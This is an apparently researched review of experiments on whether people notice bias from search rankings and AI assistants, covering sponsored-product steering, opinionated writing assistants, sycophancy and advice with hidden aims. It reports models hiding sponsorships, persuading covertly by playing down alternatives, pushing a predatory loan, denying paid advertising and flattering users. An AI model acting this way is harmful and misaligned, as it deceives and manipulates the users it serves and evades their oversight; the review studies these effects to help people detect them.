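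Everyone in an experiment could open the same web pages, and only their order differed. In the biased groups, pages favouring one candidate came first. In some experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the rival into third or fourth place.

The four American experiments used Australia's 2010 election, which participants knew almost nothing about. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 election, with undecided voters who knew the candidates well. The percentages of support below are calculated from the published vote counts.

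| Experiment | People in biased groups | Support for favoured candidate, before and after | Published increase | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 46% and 68% | 48.4% | 25% |
| San Diego, rival's page fourth | 68 | 44% and 72% | 63.3% | 15% |
| San Diego, rival's page third | 68 | 44% and 60% | 36.7% | 0% |
| US online, rival's page third | 1,400 | 50% and 69% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
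| India | 2,150 | 34% and 37% | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The published increases measure growth in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate, which makes the shifts sound larger than they are. In the US online experiment, supporters rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400, an increase of 37% but only 19 percentage points. That is still a big shift for one search. In India, the shift was less than 4 points.

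Epstein and Robertson also give a figure of 19.8% for India, which excludes 56 people who moved against the favoured candidate. They argue that a search engine could avoid showing biased rankings to such people. But they identified these 56 only after seeing how they voted, and excluding everyone who moved against the favoured candidate would produce an apparent effect even if the rankings did nothing.

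The shifts don't prove that participants were foolish. Even an ideal reader who knew nothing about Australian politics and had no reason to suspect the search engine would have learned something from the top pages, but people can't discount a slant they don't know about.

### Did noticing the bias protect people?

People who noticed the bias were at least as likely to move towards the favoured candidate. In the US online experiment, support for that candidate grew by 45% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36% among the 1,280 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In India, only ten people noticed, which is too few for a useful comparison.

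*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence. It repeated the test with Britain's 2015 election. Support for the favoured candidate grew by 68% among people who noticed the slant and by 37% among the rest, a difference too large to put down to chance.

Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a one-sided page as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. This is plausible, because someone who sees six results in a row praising David Cameron may conclude either that the search engine is biased or that there is more to be said for Cameron. Only the first is a reason to discount the results. But the researchers couldn't assign people to notice the bias, and people who noticed it may have differed in other ways. For example, these people clicked on more of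 the lower-ranked results.

Telling people about the bias reduced its effect. A banner naming the favoured candidate reduced the overall increase in support from 39% to 22%, and marking which candidate each result favoured reduced it further, to 14%. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect.

The banner also casts doubt on how the researchers measured whether people noticed bias. They asked whether anything about the search results had bothered participants, and counted those who then mentioned bias in their comments. Only 21.5% of people did so when a banner at the top of the page announced the bias, compared with 8.1% when there was no banner. Some people may have overlooked the banner, but others presumably read it and either weren't bothered or didn't comment. The researchers accept that their method gives a lower bound on how many people noticed, but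 it is still a reasonable guide to how many would complain without being asked.

### How well has the effect held up?

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested search rankings whose bias was not disguised on 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views on the topic.

| Topic | Published increase | Increase in percentage points | Noticed bias |
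|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 13 | 38.2% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 30.9% | 15 | 50.3% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 17.8% | 10 | 28.6% |

Half of the people who saw biased results about fracking noticed the bias, yet that topic had the largest shift in opinion. Epstein and Li say that around 30% to 40% of people typically notice bias when it isn't disguised. But in the British experiment, which also used undisguised rankings, only 8.1% noticed. Because the rates range from about 8% to 50%, no single figure is very reliable.

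The effect on opinions has been more consistent, at least in this group's own experiments. In a newer one, reported in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the increase grew from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three, though the biased groups included only 202 people.

The effect has less independent support than Epstein and Li's citations suggest. They say that researchers have partially or fully replicated it many times, and cite 15 works. Epstein is an author of eight of them, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. Other teams have studied related questions, such as how search results influence decisions about medical treatments.

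The experiments measured opinions just after the search, and Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may fade, perhaps within hours. Real voters also hear from friends, television and the rival campaign, although anyone controlling a search engine could repeat the bias for months.

The mock search engine showed no answer boxes, which are now common on Google. Epstein and Li report that opinions shift further when an answer box shares the bias of the results below it, and that people then look at fewer results.

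## Do users notice when an assistant promotes paid products?

Most users don't notice when an assistant includes paid promotion in its advice. In the largest experiment so far, an assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books; 61% chose one, and only 22% reported any bias.

### Ads beside the answer and ads inside it

The ads AI companies have announced so far mostly appear outside the answer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), these ads are labelled and appear below the answer for people on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Google shows ads around its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. Anthropic has pledged to keep ads out of Claude.

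ChatGPT's ads match the topic of the current conversation and don't draw on past chats (Pogorelec, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). SE Ranking, a search marketing company, tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25% to 30% of the commercial ones, about the same rate as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, 2026). Ads appeared in nearly half of conversations about video games (Southern, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, 2026). In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a prompt (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

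Like search ads, these ads are labelled and appear in their own space, and users can read the answer without them. The search studies are therefore probably the best guide to how many people recognise them. Users can also avoid the ads. At launch, they could either pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

Promotion inside an assistant's answer is harder to spot or avoid than an ad shown beside it. The same model answers the question and selects which products to mention and how favourably to describe them, so there may be no separate block of text to label. Users also can't see what the assistant would have recommended without a sponsor.

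The experiments below don't show that any major assistant secretly promotes products in this way. They show what happens when researchers tell one to.

### What models do when asked to favour a sponsor

A company might be able to make its assistant favour sponsors just by asking it to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains instructions that users don't normally see, suggested but didn't order that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

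Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Promoting products at a company's request isn't sinister in itself. A shop assistant may also recommend whatever earns the shop the most. But customers know who pays the shop assistant, while chatbot users may not know that an airline is paying the company behind the chatbot.

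In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They left out the price 21% of the time, and the models that did this most often were mostly weaker ones.

Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, and it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. Yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. So the omission doesn't have to be part of a sales strategy, but it still deprives users of the most useful clue, since readers of sponsored articles hardly ever recognised the advertising without a label.

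Checking the facts wouldn't have helped users much either. Wu and colleagues had another model check the answers, and it found no false statements about the two flights. Some models instead promoted the sponsored flight through emphasis. Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably about 95% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen the sponsors at random.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time, on average) than to users who seemed poor (49%). No user could notice this difference alone, because each user sees only their own conversation.

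Some of the recommendations could have harmed users. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

A follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that users can protect themselves with a short request for a table. The request reduced how often ten open-source models recommended sponsored products by a factor of 47 on average, and stopped two OpenAI models from recommending them at all. But a user has to think of asking, and a table is most useful when the products differ in something easy to compare, such as price.

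### The book experiment

Wu and colleagues tested models without real users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice the promotion and whether it persuades them.

The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant explored a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books and picked one to receive afterwards. They later found they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the price of their book instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments. A random fifth of the books participants saw counted as sponsored.

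Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Search | An ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label |
| Neutral chat | An assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally |
| Persuasion | The assistant had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, but participants got a warning beforehand and sponsored books had a "Sponsored" label |
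| Concealed persuasion | The assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice |

Each chat participant talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | "Detection accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
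| Neutral chat | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference. Instructing the chat assistant to persuade had a very large effect, leading about another third of participants to choose a sponsored book compared with the neutral chat.

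### How many people noticed?

The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified sponsored books, which is easy to mistake for the share of people who caught the assistant. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then identified the books they thought the assistant had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

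The average score therefore combines two things. In the persuasion version, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they identified were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

So the score was low mainly because few people reported anything. Those who noticed the persuasion usually knew which books the assistant was pushing. Even when the persuasion was concealed, 68% of the books they identified were sponsored. Readers who marked biased words in the news study also missed most of the bias but were usually right about what they marked.

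Salvi and colleagues had no version without any promotion, so the neutral chat is the closest comparison for false alarms. There, 10.7% of people reported bias, but only 38% of the books they identified were sponsored, so many of these people were probably guessing.

If we treat 10.7% as the false alarm rate, *d′* is about 0.5 for persuasion, 0.2 for concealed persuasion and 1.0 for labelled persuasion. The true values may be slightly higher, because the neutral chat put sponsored books first and some people may have noticed that.

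Users reported bias only four percentage points more often with concealed persuasion than in the neutral chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If one conversation in ten involved concealed persuasion and the rest were like the neutral chat, only about 13% of bias reports would come from conversations with concealed persuasion, when picking conversations at random would find them 10% of the time.

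Even when the persuasion was labelled, 60% of people reported no bias, although the researchers had warned them about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the assistant's arguments. Some may also have decided that promotion wasn't "bias" if the shop was open about it. So more people probably saw the labels than the 39.9% who reported bias. With the labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. That drop could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of 15 points.

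### Concealment made the assistant less persuasive

An assistant that had to hide its intentions was much less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, while concealed persuasion raised it by only 14, about 60% less.

The transcripts help explain why. Without instructions to hide anything, the models praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, and often told users a book was a perfect match for their tastes. They gave the other books short, flat descriptions or warned users about them. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. When told to hide the promotion, the models mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, and the gap fell to 29 words.

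Outright lies were rare. Models made demonstrably false positive claims about sponsored books only 3 percentage points more often than about other books.

Playing down the other books seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored ones. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The models selected their tactics during each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, users may miss the promotion, because someone on guard against sales talk will look for gushing praise, not for a lack of enthusiasm about another book. People are similarly bad at allowing for what a news source leaves out.

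Concealment did surprisingly little to reduce the number of bias reports per sponsored choice. Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary persuasion led to about three extra sponsored choices for each extra report of bias, and concealed persuasion led to about three and a half. The second figure is very imprecise, but it suggests that concealed persuasion drew less suspicion mostly because it led to fewer sponsored choices.

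This is the most encouraging result for user oversight. Users are more likely to notice when an assistant pushes hard, so an assistant that hides its persuasion has less influence. But a company might accept less influence to avoid detection, since concealed persuasion still produced far more sponsored choices than the neutral chat. Better models may also be able to persuade subtly without losing as much influence.

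One weakness is that the persuasion version ran in January and the labelled and concealed versions ran in February, so people weren't randomly assigned between the January and February versions. But the researchers recruited both groups in the same way and only a few weeks apart, so the large effect of concealment is probably real.

### Did people regret their choices?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. About 38% kept it in the persuasion version and 33% in the search version, but none of the differences between versions were statistically significant. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

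Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. In the persuasion version, 152 people had kept theirs, and 26 (17%) now switched to the dollar, compared with 10 of 133 (8%) in the search version. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created genuine conviction, not just superficial compliance.

That seems too strong. Even before they learned about the sponsorship, 62% of people in the persuasion version preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot study, almost everyone took the money. Most people evidently didn't care much about their book, whoever had recommended it.

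The 17% also includes people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to change their minds. If sponsored and unsponsored books were equally likely to be kept, about 93 of the 152 people had a sponsored one. If all 26 switchers came from that group, 28% of those with a sponsored book changed their minds.

The experiment also made the steering fairly harmless. The assistant searched the catalogue for the five books that best matched the user's request, and the software randomly chose one to sponsor, so the sponsored book was on average about as suitable as the others. Participants were equally confident in every version that their book was a good fit, and they rated the chats a better experience than the search page.

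As with search ads, people can miss a promotion without losing anything. But real sponsors are companies that expect to make more money if the assistant recommends them, not a random selection of the best matches. A user who ends up with the flight that costs nearly twice as much is clearly worse off.

### Two earlier experiments

The first clear test of this kind of steering had a more optimistic result for detection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed two products with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant asked about their preferences and subtly favoured one product, though it had instructions not to lie.

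Despite the title, about 61% of participants noticed the steering. The other 39% did not.

The researchers varied which product the assistant favoured, and people were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a product when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the other one. They infer that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. The effect was weaker among people who noticed the steering, but still significant. Similarly, people who noticed biased search rankings were still influenced by them.

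Several things could explain why 61% of people noticed steering in this experiment, compared with 22% in the book experiment. With only two products, it is easier to see which one an assistant is promoting. GPT-4 may also have been less subtle than the models of 2026. And people might say that almost any shopping assistant is trying to influence them. Without a comparable figure for a neutral assistant, we cannot tell how many of the 61% had detected actual steering.

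*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested ads in a wider range of conversations. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 people that the study was about its personality. They asked participants to spend about two minutes on each of four tasks, such as planning meals, writing stories or drafting cover letters, and then three minutes using the chatbot however they liked. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with products worked into them, and some got such ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. The chatbot advertised products about eight times in an average conversation.

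About half of the people who got the labelled ads (29 of them) didn't notice the label. Only four clicked on it.

Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of participants who got ads noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One said that the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Another noticed links to the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn, and assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better researched.

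Assistants often mention brands and link to websites for good reasons, so a paid mention looks just like an ordinary one, and users can mistake the advertiser for a source the assistant consulted. This is a new way for recognition to fail. Readers of a sponsored newspaper article may miss the label, but they wouldn't normally think the journalist had consulted the advertiser as a source.

There was no sign that hidden ads lowered users' ratings of the chatbot. Participants who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o gave the highest ratings of any group for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. Those who got labelled ads from the same model gave lower ratings, perhaps because the label made them suspicious. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. Hidden ads that don't lower ratings would be a serious problem for a developer who trains an assistant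 on those ratings.

An AI judge rated answers with ads less favourably than the participants did. When the researchers had GPT-4o score a smaller model's answers on a standard test, it gave the version with ads lower scores in every category. The judge and the participants scored different models on different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Some users did notice that the chatbot was advertising. One said the chatbot had "absolutely" been told to advertise, because most chatbots don't behave like that. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, while four clicked on the label. One user asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times.

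Users who suspect that an assistant is advertising may ask it whether it is, but the instructions that make it promote a product can also affect its answer. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

### Would ordinary users do better?

People in these experiments had some advantages over ordinary users. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, so the participants may have been unusually suspicious. The researchers also asked participants directly whether they had noticed any bias, which nobody does in ordinary use.

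Tang and colleagues' chatbot also advertised at every opportunity. They point out that less frequent ads might annoy users less but be even harder to detect. A single product mention in a week of conversations doesn't give users the pattern to notice that eight mentions in one short session would.

In other ways, the experiments made promotion harder to detect than usual. Participants in the book experiment weren't allowed to look up the books elsewhere, and the typical session took only 11 minutes. Someone who uses an assistant every day might discover that it keeps recommending the same shop, or that the hotels it suggests are always cheaper on another website. Or they might trust it so much that they stop checking. No short experiment can show which of these would happen more often.

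The stakes were also very low, since Werner and colleagues' participants weren't really buying anything and a disappointing novel wastes only a few evenings. People would presumably be more careful with a laptop or a loan. It's also easier to find out that you overpaid for a flight than that you would have enjoyed another book more. But many people know less about loans than about novels, and can't easily tell good financial advice from bad. The question is becoming more practical because OpenAI now allows some health and finance ads in ChatGPT, though these are separate from its answers (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

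Finally, the models in all these experiments promoted products because researchers had told them to, so the results are most informative about companies that deliberately steer their users. Werner and colleagues point out that an assistant could also come to favour certain products by accident, for instance because its training data mentioned them more often. Such a preference might be weaker than a deliberate sales pitch and lack the superlatives that gave some of the assistants away, and there would be no sponsor to disclose.

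## Do users notice when an assistant pushes a view or flatters them?

Most users don't notice when an assistant pushes a view. In two experiments published in 2026 on opinionated writing assistants, about three-quarters of users called one-sided suggestions reasonable and balanced, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's. Flattery seems even harder to notice, because people tend to trust an assistant more when it takes their side.

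Users who suspect a sales pitch can at least look for the product. When an assistant pushes an opinion or flatters them, there may be no product or sponsor to find, so they have to judge the slant from the answer alone.

### An opinionated writing assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

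Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, so they didn't simply accept its suggestions. Yet those given the assistant that favoured social media argued that social media is good about twice as often as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

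The researchers then asked people about the assistant.

| | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Thought it had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

People were three times as likely to object to the slant when it went against them. Even then, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% thought the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

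The 30% may overstate how many people detected the slant. No group used a neutral assistant, so the experiment can't measure how often people see a slant that isn't there. People often see balanced news as hostile to their side, and some of these writers might have objected to any assistant that raised points against their view. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until people had finished writing to ask what they had believed beforehand, so anyone the assistant had won over might have misremembered and said they had agreed with it all along.

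The 10% figure is also less damning than it looks. Someone arguing that social media is harmful would expect suggestions about cyberbullying. To notice the bias, they would have to realise that the assistant would have made the same suggestions to someone arguing the opposite.

### Did warnings help?

Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026) reports the results, and Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

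In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so writing with the assistant seems to have influenced people beyond the arguments it gave.

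About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted as well. This suggests that reading the suggestions can be enough to change someone's opinion. The evidence is weaker than for the main result because these people chose not to accept any suggestions and may already have differed from the others.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so it could show how much each person's opinion changed. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of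 people who wrote alone did not change.

According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since it divided 1,097 people among several groups and four topics.

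The experiments on one-sided evidence help explain the failure, because people in them leaned towards the arguments they had seen even when they knew that others were missing. A writer who has been warned about bias still doesn't know what she would have thought without the assistant. By the time she answers the survey, she may also have written several sentences in favour of the assistant's position, and people sometimes infer what they believe from what they have written. The banner warning about biased search rankings did reduce their effect, but it appeared above the results while people were using them. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings about writing assistants may likewise have to appear beside the suggestions.

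### How common is flattery?

In these experiments, researchers had told the assistant to take a side. Sycophancy is more common because ordinary assistants flatter users without any such instruction. The best-known study is Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. It tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three kinds of prompt:

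| Prompts | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 47% | – |

The study's headline finding is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The 87% in the table depends on this reading.

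The percentages for personal advice and harmful acts count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For the typical model, 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice did so. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so the models are now old.

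Newer models still flatter users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one benchmark. When they told it to put accuracy before agreement, the rate fell to 55%.

### Do people see through flattery?

Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read an answer that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, after an approving answer than after a disapproving one.

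| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering answers more, and often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier version of the paper, people mentioned objectivity about as often whether or not the AI had flattered them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) takes this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

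That is probably right, but the comparison is odd, because the "non-sycophantic" chatbot in the real-conflict experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". One chatbot had to approve of people and the other had to condemn them, whatever they had done. People described both as objective, so they apparently missed slant in both directions.

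Because there was no neutral chatbot, the table also can't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral answers as approval.

People may overlook flattery because it is seldom obvious. According to Stanford, the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. As with news, such omissions are harder to notice than what an answer contains.

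Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, thinks people know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Familiarity with AI didn't remove these effects. That counts against an objection to the autocomplete study from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, which is that the participants may not have understood the technology.

Naveed and Fain found less harm. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. Each of 200 people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and flattery made no detectable difference to the quality of the final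 emails.

People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. They rated the most sycophantic version about the same as the ordinary model, so the extra flattery didn't make them noticeably warier. In a separate test, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. The people giving ratings had little chance to discover this difference because they were discussing a four-day week. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could also easily have missed modest differences in ratings.

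If developers train an assistant on ratings like these, users do worse than fail to report flattery, because their ratings reward it.

### Why agreement is a poor cue

People seem to judge whether an answer is biased partly by whether they agree with it. This is natural, since a person who has thought about a question has some reason to trust her conclusion, and an adviser who reaches the same one looks competent.

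An adviser's agreement is evidence that you are right only if the adviser would be less likely to agree when you are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a friend backs you in 80% of the arguments where you are right and 30% of those where you are wrong. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are right, her support should raise it to 73%, which is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30). If an assistant backs you in 95% of the arguments where you are right and 90% of those where you are wrong, its support should raise your estimate from the same starting point to only 51%.

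In any one conversation, an honest friend and a biased or flattering assistant may give you exactly the same answer. They differ in what they would have told you if you had been wrong, which you never see. So you can't tell whether an assistant agrees with you because you are right, because it leans your way with everyone, or because it repeats whatever each user believes.

People also have little motive to check an argument they agree with, because they look for flaws when they dislike the conclusion. In the social media experiment, participants who shared the assistant's views accepted more of its suggestions and were less likely to find them unbalanced.

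Telling an assistant the same story from the other side can expose flattery. Naveed and Fain gave a model paired accounts of the same conflict and counted how often it cleared both people of blame. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' comments, describes a user who discovered ChatGPT's flattery by posing as a different person. But people have to be suspicious already to go to that trouble.

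Users are often right, so an assistant that agrees with them isn't always flattering them. A user's disagreement with an answer isn't a reliable sign of bias either, because people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as slanted against them (the hostile media effect). A user who reports only the answers she dislikes will report some honest criticism and miss most of the flattery.

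### Advice with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how advice from an assistant affects users' beliefs when the advice is bad for them. The study, called PUPPET, had 1,035 participants in the US and UK. Each chose an everyday question about money, health, privacy, work or relationships, and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated the statement again.

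Two-thirds of participants had an assistant with a hidden aim, which was instructed not to let the user realise this. Harmful aims included making lonely people depend on the chatbot and steering shoppers towards sponsored products. Benign aims included encouraging people to seek support offline and pointing out cheaper alternatives. Some assistants also received a profile of the user's personality and values. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

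| Assistant's aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Benign | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The harmful assistants moved people's beliefs by about 10 points, and the benign ones hardly moved them. Giving the assistants information about the user's personality made no significant difference.

The minus signs on the two figures for benign assistants may be wrong. Shen and colleagues say that a positive number means movement towards the assistant's aim, and they report an average of 5.8 for all the assistants with hidden aims. But the four figures in the table average about 4.2, assuming groups of similar size. If both benign figures are positive, the average is 5.8, so the benign assistants may have moved people slightly in the intended direction. Either way, the harmful assistants had a much larger effect.

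This doesn't mean people find bad advice more convincing, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the benign assistants often argued for things people already believed. Someone who rates the value of rest at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, whereas someone who rates overwork at 20 can rise by 80. The paper cites similar ceiling effects in research on politically slanted chatbots.

The size of the change also varied a lot between people. Among everyone whose assistant had a hidden aim, the median change was only 2 points, so a minority must have moved far enough to pull up the average. The researchers repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, whose ratings changed by about 16 points on average, as they had with GPT-4o. But that figure counts changes in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden aim, so it isn't good evidence that Gemini steered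 people equally well.

The study focused on changes in belief, so it is stronger evidence that hidden steering works than that people fail to notice it. It also suggests that the steering could be detected in the conversations. Two trained annotators read a sample of 17 conversations and rated, from 1 to 5, how far the assistant was pursuing a hidden aim. Average ratings were between 4 and 5 for each kind of assistant with a hidden aim and below 2 for those without one.

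The sample is tiny, and the annotators, unlike users, knew what to look for. They also gave high ratings to the assistants with benign aims, so a user who notices that an assistant is pushing still has to work out whether the push is harmful.

### What gave the slant away?

Of the things that might help users notice slant, an assistant's opposition to their own view has the clearest evidence. It raised the share of writers who objected from 10% to 30%. The word-marking study of news also found that people were worse at spotting biased language that suited their politics. But most people whose view the assistant opposed still didn't object. Opposition may also increase false alarms as much as correct detections, and no experiment here measured both.

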